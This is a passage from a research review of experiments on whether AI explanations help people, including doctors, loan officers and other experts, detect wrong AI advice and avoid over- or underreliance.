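This arithmetic made Bansal and colleagues suspicious of earlier results. They list eight comparisons in which explanations had seemed to help people make decisions, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time without help and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have scored higher by copying its answers.

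The researchers therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they could earn an extra bonus only by scoring above 90%, which was higher than they would have scored by copying the AI.

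The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a written rationale of up to two sentences for the logic questions.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show.

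The logic questions come close to directly testing how persuasive a written rationale can be. No software at the time could write reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote them by hand. The researcher condensed a test preparation book's explanations of the correct answers. The book had no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researcher composed some in the same tone and of similar length. When the AI was wrong, participants who read these arguments did worse than people who saw only the answer and its confidence score. Language models can now produce such arguments for almost any answer.

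Few participants seem to have used the explanations to test the AI. Of the coded answers from participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. More, 9%, mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer, alongside the evidence for the AI's answer, when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer themselves. Highlights selected by a person did not improve accuracy either, although on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

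The book reviews were an exception, because highlights for the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, instead of reducing it. The researchers suggest that the AI's errors on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to ignore it. One participant gave up on the AI after following it to two wrong answers. The researchers' suggestion fits the participants' comments, but the experiment did not test it.

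The car study found a small benefit from written rationales, much like the loan example. Half of the participants saw rationales written by GPT-5.1. Their odds of a correct decision, meaning the number of correct decisions for each incorrect one, were 1.16 times as high as those of participants who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). This is a difference of only about 2.9 percentage points. The result is significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues preregistered, but they calculate that an experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more.

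Here is what happened in the two groups that saw only the overall advice, with or without a rationale:

| Out of 100 decisions | Advice only | Advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Correct advice rejected | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Right decisions in total | 61.8 | 63.9 |

Across all four groups, rationales significantly increased acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. There is no sign that people got better at catching errors, and the researchers say the gain is not evidence that they did.

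The participants' main problem was underreliance. They rejected the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. Always accepting it would have made them right 75% of the time, and no group came close to that. When people trust a fairly good adviser too little, a rationale that merely persuades them will help, but it would hurt people who knew more about cars than the AI did.

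### Explanations that people could check

Explanations can expose an AI's errors as well as persuade people. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error.

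The mazes came in three sizes. In the small ones, with 10 squares on each side, drawing the path made no difference to overreliance, because people could solve them easily enough without it. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, drawing the path clearly reduced overreliance. A further analysis found that it also increased overall accuracy, so people were not just rejecting more of the AI's advice, right or wrong.

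The researchers then gave another group the same path as a long list of written steps, such as "left, up, right". The list contains all the information in the drawing, but a person has to trace each step on the maze to use it. Overreliance was higher than with the drawn path in both the medium and the large mazes. The written directions did not reduce overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

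Two more experiments changed how easy it was to check the AI's answer and how much a correct answer paid. In the first, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, although that group is too small to show that nobody would. In the second, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. They accepted fewer wrong answers at 50 cents, so overreliance depends partly on whether people have a reason to check.

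The drawn path is an unusually helpful explanation because it works like a proof. If the path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct. Highlighted words in a review, or a SHAP attribution for a loan, show what influenced the model, but even careful study of them can't prove that the model is right.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this more ordinary kind of explanation in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from five options, including surgeon, physician and professor. A simple model suggested an answer. For about half of the participants, LIME highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

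A person who accepts a wrong suggestion may simply have made the same mistake independently. To reduce this problem, the researchers asked 12 volunteers to classify biographies that the model had got wrong, and kept only those on which the volunteers' most common answer differed from the model's. They ended up with 14. They then measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

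$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is its lowest possible value with five options. The score *d* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The easiest biography scored 0.1, meaning 92% of people gave the same answer, and the hardest scored 0.66, meaning 47% did.

With highlights, people accepted fewer of the model's errors on easy biographies. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people accepted slightly more errors with highlights than without. The change in effect with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039). Someone who is already fairly sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the model relied on the wrong words, but someone torn between two professions has nothing to check the highlights against.

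The result is less solid than the title suggests. When the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the groups with and without highlights did not differ significantly at any level. A similar analysis of how often people chose the correct profession found the same trend, but not a significant one. Even on easy biographies, people made more mistakes when shown a wrong suggestion with highlights than with no AI. Because the analysis covered only wrong suggestions, it can't show whether highlights also made people reject correct ones.

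### A written rationale with the evidence beside it

If checking is what matters, people should do well when they can look at the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, but half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could either use the model's verdict or choose to do more research.

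One group got a rationale for the verdict. For the windmill claim, the rationale quoted a passage from the evidence about how quickly a turbine on a good site pays back its energy. Another group got an explanation of the model's level of certainty, which pointed to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage. All three groups could open the two documents the model had used.

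The rationales changed how much people read. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document for every claim, compared with 57% of those who got a rationale for the verdict and 55% of those who got an explanation of its certainty. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdicts, right or wrong. The table shows their acceptance rates beside those from the car study:

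| Task and explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, none | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Cars, written rationale | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| Claims, none | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| Claims, rationale for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| Claims, explanation of certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |

In both studies, people accepted both correct and wrong advice slightly more often when they saw a rationale for the answer, and the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed. They accepted both slightly less often when the explanation described the model's uncertainty. For the claims, these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gaps for cars and claims are not directly comparable, because choosing to do more research is a milder step than declaring the AI wrong.

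Warren and colleagues find the result hopeful. They cite earlier fact-checking experiments in which fluent summaries persuaded people of false conclusions, and suggest that their own rationales did less damage because they quoted the evidence. This could be true, but every participant had access to the documents. Testing whether the evidence protected people would have required a group that read the rationales without it.

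Having the documents did not guarantee a good check. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics, even though false claims can also come with many statistics.

### Does ease of checking explain the mixed results?

Zhang and colleagues connect their findings to a theory by Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help people rely on AI appropriately only when people can use them to verify the answer. This accounts for why explanations helped with hard mazes but with easy biographies. A large maze is hard because it takes a lot of effort to solve, but it has one clear solution, and the drawn path makes that solution much quicker to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one. It is hard because more than one answer seems plausible, and the highlighted words don't show which is right.

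The theory also fits the logic questions, where checking an argument for an answer takes about as much thought as solving the problem. It fits the cars too, because a buyer would need to know the market to check the claim that a price is fair for the mileage.

Several results fit the theory less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the drawn path would reduce overreliance in the medium-sized mazes by saving people work, but they found no clear reduction. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That is possible, but it means that the theory cannot be used to predict how much easier checking has to become before overreliance falls.

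The results for beer and book reviews are harder to explain by how easy the answers were to check. The task and the highlighting method were the same, and people could check both kinds of review by reading them. Yet when the AI was wrong, highlights for its answer reduced accuracy on one kind and improved it on the other. What people had learned about the AI's mistakes as they worked may have mattered more than ease of checking.

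Making evidence easy to check does not ensure that people check it well. In the fact-checking study, the evidence was one click away and most people opened it, but they still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

Ease of checking also explains only half of the pattern. If an explanation is too hard to check, people should do no better with it than without it, as happened with the written maze directions. This does not explain why explanations made people accept more wrong answers to the logic questions, which requires the explanation to be persuasive as well. Only the arguments did harm, perhaps because a well-written argument gives people a reason to believe an answer, which a list of turns does not.

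The evidence is also limited because only the maze experiments directly varied the effort of checking while keeping the task the same. For the other studies, answers were judged easy or hard to verify after the results were known, so the label "checkable" could be applied to whatever worked. The studies also differ in ways unrelated to checking. Bansal and colleagues compared showing an explanation with showing the AI's answer and a confidence score, while Vasconcelos and colleagues compared it with showing the answer alone. An explanation has less to add when people already know how confident the AI is.

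The loan officer is more like the car buyers than like someone solving a maze. She can check the 5 missed payments against the applicant's file, but she can't check whether the applicant would repay the loan, and if she rejects the application, she will never find out.

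## How domain experience and AI knowledge change the reading

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special skill in the task. A loan officer with twenty years in the job might be harder to mislead. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of the field, illustrates this view with a hypothetical case in which an AI wrongly decides that a patient does not need emergency heart surgery and gives a false explanation. The survey predicts that doctors would be "more immune" to the false information than patients, because they know medicine. Several experiments have tested this idea on real experts.

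### What each kind of experience contributes

Suppose three of the lender's employees see the same line, "missed payments: −9". The first, a veteran loan officer, opens the file and finds that the applicant missed all 5 payments during one long hospital stay. The model has no data on the hospital stay, so she may have good reason to overrule it. Her task expertise lets her check the advice against the case, but her work hasn't taught her what the −9 is measured against.

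A data scientist who has never approved a loan would ask who is in the reference sample. Her knowledge of AI lets her judge which conclusions the explanation can support, but she might not think to check whether the applicant had been in the hospital.

The last employee knows little about lending or AI but has used a similar tool every day for a year. He reads the charts quickly and correctly as long as they keep the design he is used to. If red used to mean a higher risk of default and now means a higher score, he will read the new charts backwards until he notices something odd.

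Experience can also mislead each of them. If the officer has long believed that people with short employment records are bad borrowers, an explanation that cites short employment will convince her whether the advice is right or wrong. She may also reject good advice because an input seems irrelevant to her. The data scientist may trust the −9 because she knows the proof behind SHAP, and then mistake a correct number for a good reason to reject the loan.

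Familiarity with the subject can change how people respond to the same type of explanation. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) explained an AI's classifications of handwritten digits to 96 people by showing them similar examples. Participants' response times and their ratings of the system's correctness and helpfulness changed when the digits came from Kannada, an Indian script they did not know.

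Task expertise can also make an explanation unnecessary. Baer and colleagues cite an image experiment in which people often succeeded even though the heatmaps marked the wrong places, probably because they could recognise the objects without help. An expert's good decisions therefore don't prove that she understood the explanation she was shown.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how well task expertise protects doctors from wrong advice. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and some diagnostic advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that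 it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

| Diagnoses of the two patients with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| One right, one wrong | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |

The paper reports the first and last rows, and the middle row is the remainder. Together they imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%.

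Radiologists were therefore safer, but they were also more accurate when the advice was right. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice for radiologists, and about 38 points lower for the other physicians, so expertise raised accuracy in general without reducing the gap.

No doctors diagnosed the patients without advice, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped especially far in two cases that tested areas where doctors often miss problems, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A doctor who knows these blind spots can check them, but general experience may not be enough.

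Radiologists were better at noticing wrong advice than their diagnoses suggest. On a seven-point scale, they rated the quality of wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. They also rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, but this belief made no significant difference to their accuracy. If a hospital asks its radiologists whether they are sceptical of AI, their answers may therefore be reassuring but a poor guide to how they use its advice.

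### Arrows that always pointed to the right place

The advice in that experiment came without markings on the X-rays. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same patients but added arrows to half of the images each doctor saw. The arrows pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. This time, all the advice was correct. The analysis covered 222 physicians and six patients. Two other patients were left out, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault removed the arrows.

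Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.120). The reported model did not test whether the effect differed between the two groups, so these results do not show that arrows help only non-specialists. The radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve, though the arrows seem to have helped them considerably on the hardest case.

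The experiment cannot show that arrows are safe, because the suggested diagnosis was always right. Accuracy meant agreeing with it, so a doctor who agreed every time without looking at a single X-ray would have scored 100%. If arrows make doctors more willing to accept any advice, the experiment would count that only as an improvement. It measured a reduction in underreliance. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have failed to dismiss wrong advice, as doctors in the first experiment often did. Trials with biased or unsafe advice are a better test of safety.

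Radiologists who believed the advice came from an AI were more confident in their diagnoses, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale (p < 0.0001), but not significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest that radiologists may think an AI examines the image differently from a person, and so see its agreement as independent confirmation.

### Experts and the wrong bird

Researchers have to vary the explanation separately from the advice to find out how experts handle a faulty explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report a further analysis in *Imperfections of XAI*. The two papers have the same team, task and number of participants, so they probably describe one experiment and should not count as separate evidence.

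A quiz divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person then named the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and again after seeing the AI's answer with an explanation. Some got a sentence about the bird's features, and others got the three photographs that the AI treated as most similar.

The AI identified six of the birds correctly. For half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the explanation did not fit the species the AI had named. For example, one explanation described a Cerulean Warbler as having a grey head, which the species does not have. As in the architecture experiment, an "incorrect" explanation could therefore still be faithful to the model.

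Non-experts named only about 7% of the birds correctly on their own and 44% with the AI, close to the AI's own 50%. Their accuracy depended on the explanation:

| Explanation shown to non-experts | Fits the AI's answer | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Three photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Experts' accuracy rose from about 47% alone to 56% with the AI, which was higher than the AI's accuracy on its own. They were also more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the AI suggested a wrong one.

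But this resistance weakened when the photographs matched the AI's wrong answer. When the AI contradicted an expert's correct answer, the expert kept that answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Three matching pictures of the wrong species apparently made the AI's answer more convincing. Mismatched pictures could reveal the mistake, and some even showed the right bird. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler but showed three Tennessee Warblers beside its answer, a clue that only someone who can tell the two species apart can use.

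For sentences, the difference between fitting and ill-fitting explanations was much smaller, at 9 percentage points, and in the opposite direction. Experts were therefore vulnerable when wrong advice came with clear and consistent visual support. The loan officer faces a similar risk when an applicant's file mistakenly includes another customer's missed payments, because the attribution will fit the wrong advice perfectly.

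Whether wrong explanations harm non-experts more than experts depends on the measure. When the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong, the effect of the explanation's correctness differed significantly between experts and non-experts. The 2025 paper concludes that correctness mattered more to non-experts, although it describes the direction of the difference inconsistently. The analysis found no significant difference between the groups in how much wrong explanations reduced final accuracy.

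The experts also succeeded under unusual conditions, because the researchers deliberately made half of the AI's answers in the experiment wrong. The AI had correctly identified 1,609 (86%) of the 1,864 photographs the researchers chose from. When an AI is right that often, bird experts who overrule it freely might do worse than if they copied it.

### Journalists and crowdworkers

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 journalists with 406 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Participants judged how truthful eight news items were, before and after seeing a rating from a simulated AI. Two of the ratings were badly wrong, with one presenting a true story as fake and the other a fake story as true.

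One version of the system showed only the rating. Another added highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third added a written rationale. People prepared these explanations, so they represent what a very good system might produce.

With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' went from 88% to 89%, which was not a significant change. Crowdworkers who read the written rationales came close to the journalists' level. One possible reason is that the rationales could include facts from outside the article that crowdworkers might not know. Journalists might already know those facts or be able to recognise a dubious story without them.

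The evidence about journalists is weak because only 8 to 10 of them used each version, so a useful effect could easily have gone undetected. The journalists also had less to gain, since they were already more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

Both groups followed the AI less when its rating was wrong, but crowdworkers still followed it much more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the written rationales led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Their main analysis of the wrong ratings compares the two groups rather than the three versions, so it is better evidence about expertise than about rationales. Crowdworkers did report significantly more trust in the system when it gave them explanations.

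Self-rated media literacy was a poor substitute for professional experience. Crowdworkers who rated their own media literacy highly were about as accurate without AI as those who rated it low, and less accurate than journalists with similar ratings.

### Tutors who overruled a better adviser

People in a relevant job are not always better at the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise here meant recognising a particular effort, so "good job" was not enough. Everyone first completed a short training module. The AI advice came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right 80% of the time.

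Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the other participants 71.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over all conditions, the tutors were right significantly less often, at 71.2% against 74.7%. They accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

The paper's figures make it possible to calculate how much correct advice each group accepted. If *a* is that share and *o* is overreliance, then with an AI that is right 80% of the time,

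$$\text{accuracy} = 0.8\,a + 0.2\,(1 - o)$$

For tutors who saw only the AI's answer, accuracy was 0.703 and overreliance was 0.660, so *a* is about 0.794. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Group and advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, answer only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 13.4 |
| Others, answer only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 11.1 |
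| Tutors, with written rationale | 84.5% | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Others, with written rationale | 88.4% | 79.7% | 8.7 |

The tutors were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. They mostly followed it less, and because the advice was usually right, this hurt them more than it helped. Written rationales significantly increased overreliance overall but had no significant effect on accuracy, even though people spent several seconds longer on each decision.

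The AI's wrong answers in this task would have been hard to catch, since both groups got slightly more than half of the same kind of items wrong without AI. When the AI gave a wrong answer, the error rate rose by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the other group.

These tutors were probably not experts at judging praise. They were 22 on average, and their scores showed no advantage when they worked without AI. Their training may have given them the confidence to overrule the AI without the skill to do so well, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The bird study avoided treating occupation as expertise by sorting people with a quiz.

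### What AI knowledge adds

People who understand explanation methods should make fewer out-of-scope inferences, but the evidence for this is thin. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), a critique of SHAP and related methods, argues that even data scientists "do not have a clear mental model" of what such an analysis tells them. It cites Kaur and colleagues (2020), who observed and surveyed data scientists interpreting tools that included the SHAP software. This agrees with the interviews in which practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

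The critique also draws on Passi and Jackson (2018), who spent time with a company's data science team. The team used its intuition about which features should matter to develop its models. When colleagues outside the team found some of the important features strange, a data scientist reminded them that machine-learning models do not approach data as people do. The reminder is true, but people could use it to dismiss any warning. If someone had said it about asthma in the pneumonia model, a doctor with a sound objection might have kept quiet.

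Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, found hints in a case study that people's backgrounds affect how they perceive an explanation. People familiar with the technical side of computing differed from the rest most noticeably in confidence and in how understandable they found the explanations. Ehsan and Riedl treat this as a reason for further research, and suggest showing the same explanation to engineers and to ordinary passengers of self-driving cars. The case study compared perceptions, so it does not show which group understood the system better.

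In the second X-ray experiment, each additional point on a five-point scale of self-rated AI knowledge was associated with 1.34 times the odds of a correct diagnosis (p = 0.042) and with greater confidence. But the advice was always correct, so doctors who reported more AI knowledge may have judged it better or may just have been more willing to agree with it. In the first experiment, where some of the advice was wrong, none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured significantly predicted which doctors would follow it.

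Experiments with the general public, such as the 200-person study of what explanations leave open, can't settle this question either, because they include few people with much AI knowledge. A useful test would give data scientists and lay readers the same explanations of right and wrong advice, then count the unsupported conclusions each group draws and record the decisions it makes.

### Habits learned from one tool

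People can easily mistake familiarity with a display for an understanding of the method behind it. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows SHAP and LIME attributions together with rules extracted from the same model. Its charts use darker colours for larger contributions and larger squares for ranges of values that appear in more rules, so a large square does not imply a large effect on the prediction. Someone who has spent years with charts on which bigger symbols mean bigger effects would probably look at the squares first and draw the wrong conclusion.

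Three specialists evaluated the tool and found it useful for identifying influential inputs and avoiding too much trust in a prediction. The one with no background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the difficulty is understandable, because subject knowledge can help a reader judge whether a rule is plausible but doesn't explain why a frequently used rule may have a small attribution.

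People also adjust their trust in a tool as they use it, sometimes after only a few cases. Gaube and colleagues compared how doctors in their two experiments rated correct advice shown without arrows. Doctors who believed the advice came from an AI rated it 4.96 out of 7 in the first experiment, where two of the eight suggestions were wrong, and 5.28 in the second, where none were. Ratings of advice supposedly from a radiologist were almost identical in the two experiments, at 5.28 and 5.26. The experiments had different participants, recruited two years apart, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits other research in which people forgave an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's.

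Conversely, people can learn to rely too much on a system that starts well. In the tutoring experiment, the researchers had the AI get the first five tasks right so that participants would not lose confidence in it. Every participant had this start, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed to overreliance. A lender that trains its loan officers on clear-cut cases could produce the same effect by accident.

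### When experts are safer

Task expertise does not push trust in one direction. Among the earlier studies that Spitzer and colleagues review, one found that more experienced practitioners in manufacturing were more accepting of explanations, while a chess experiment found that expertise reduced trust. Neither result shows that experts are safer. That depends on whether they reject the right pieces of advice, and on how good they are compared with the AI:

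| Task | AI alone | Experts alone | Experts with AI | Others alone | Others with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 75% | 88% | 89% | 73% | 82% |
| Birds | 50% | 47% | 56% | 7% | 44% |
| Praise for students | 80% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 76% |

The figures for the bird and praise tasks combine different types of explanation. The journalists were more accurate than the AI, so they could resist its mistakes but had little to gain from its help. The bird experts were about as accurate as the AI but made different mistakes, so they could correct some of its errors and learn from some of its right answers. The tutors were less accurate than the AI, and relying on their own judgment held them back.

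The claim that experts are safer therefore holds best for people who have proven skill in the task itself and can see the evidence and judge it for themselves. Even they are only partly protected, since radiologists got about half of the diagnoses wrong when the advice was wrong. A job title is weaker grounds for confidence, as the tutors show. The claim is unproven for people with AI knowledge, because none of these experiments compared how well people with and without that knowledge detect wrong advice.

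A bank could test its loan officers by giving them old applications with known outcomes and adding some wrong advice. But the bank only knows the outcomes of loans it granted, so the test would show whether officers can catch a bad recommendation to approve one of those loans. It would be a much weaker test of whether they can recognise a good borrower among the people the bank usually turns away.

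## Explanations in clinical decisions when the advice is wrong

Doctors often find out whether they were right, unlike a bank that turns a borrower away. Researchers can therefore give clinicians real cases, include some bad advice and count the mistakes. A few teams have done this to test whether explanations protect patients when the AI is wrong and the clinician has no special training in AI.

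### A pneumonia model that was really measuring age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

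Two vignettes had no AI predictions and measured the clinicians' baseline accuracy. In six others, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions for the three diseases. Three of those six used a standard model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The paper's abstract does not describe the ninth vignette. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see saliency maps on the X-rays.

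The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its saliency map highlighted features of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The map therefore showed that the model used irrelevant features, and a clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

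| AI support | Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with saliency maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with saliency maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models. (The rounded figures in the table give 2.2.) The confidence interval for this recovery runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have done nothing or may have helped a fair amount. They clearly did not recover the whole loss, since even at the favourable end of the interval in the last row, clinicians were 4.9 points less accurate than without AI.

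There is no sign that the maps made the biased predictions more persuasive, whereas hand-written arguments did have that effect for the law school questions. The maps may have helped slightly with both kinds of model, although the 1.5-point difference for the standard model could easily be due to chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose that a share *q* of patients get biased predictions and the rest get standard ones, all with saliency maps. The gains and losses cancel out when

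$$4.4\,(1-q) = 9.1\,q, \qquad q = \frac{4.4}{13.5} \approx 33\%$$

Without the maps, the same calculation gives about 20%. Few models are likely to be biased for a fifth of all patients, which might reassure a hospital. But a model like the one in the example would overstate the risk of pneumonia for old people in particular. The hospital's average accuracy could rise even if younger patients got most of the benefit and older patients bore most of the harm.

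HealthDay (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that clinicians may be unable to serve as "a backstop against flawed AI". (Press reports differ on the size of the experiment. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants, while the abstract's figure of 457 counts only those who completed at least one vignette after random assignment.)

### Why highlighted bones were not a warning

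The maps may have been too vague. A clinician who sees a bright patch on a collarbone has to work out that the model is responding to bone density and that bone density reflects age. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes a similar problem with skin images. A doctor who finds something medically relevant in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it, but she can't be sure, because the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark.

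Alternatively, the clinicians may have known too little about AI. Only someone who knows that models can learn patterns unrelated to the disease would see highlighted bones as a warning. Anyone else might think the AI had found a sign of pneumonia that people can't see. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which fits either account.

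Clinicians may also have lacked the time or patience to study the maps. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it only compared people with and without saliency maps. It did not test the effects of different training, clearer maps or more time.

None of the three accounts covers a clinician who sees that the prediction is unreliable and still makes the wrong diagnosis. The cases were hard, and clinicians were only 73% accurate without AI. A clinician who dismisses the prediction of pneumonia still has to decide whether the patient has heart failure, lung disease or pneumonia after all, and she can't order another test in a vignette.

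### Where intensive-care physicians looked

If lack of time were the main problem, physicians who slowed down over bad advice should have spent some of that time on the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded what 19 intensive-care physicians looked at in a simulated hospital room. The room had a mannequin as the patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI, and an experimenter played the nurse.

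The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician examined the patient and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physician could keep or change the original doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some unsafe. Four explanations appeared at the same time, including a ranking of inputs by importance and examples from the training data.

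Unsafe recommendations got more attention. The eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). But almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Explanations averaged 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

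The physicians therefore had time to look longer at suspicious advice but don't seem to have turned to the explanations for help. This is weak evidence that lack of time isn't the whole answer. The study had too few participants to detect a modest increase in attention to the explanations, and a physician can look at a chart without understanding it or understand it at a glance. An intensive-care ward is also busier than a simulation.

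After seeing the advice, physicians chose noradrenaline doses that differed from safe recommendations by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from unsafe ones by 0.30. But for fluid, the gap was no larger for unsafe recommendations (155 ml an hour) than for safe ones (171 ml an hour). The difference for noradrenaline may mean that physicians rejected the unsafe advice, or only that the unsafe doses were further from anything they would normally prescribe. Every physician saw the explanations, so the study can't show what they would have done without them.

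Asking the physicians which explanations they looked at most would have been misleading, because their usefulness ratings for each type were unrelated to how often they looked at it. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall and the training examples only 1.4, yet they looked at the training examples about six times as much as their size would predict, more than any other explanation. Perhaps they looked at the examples for so long because the examples were hard to understand.

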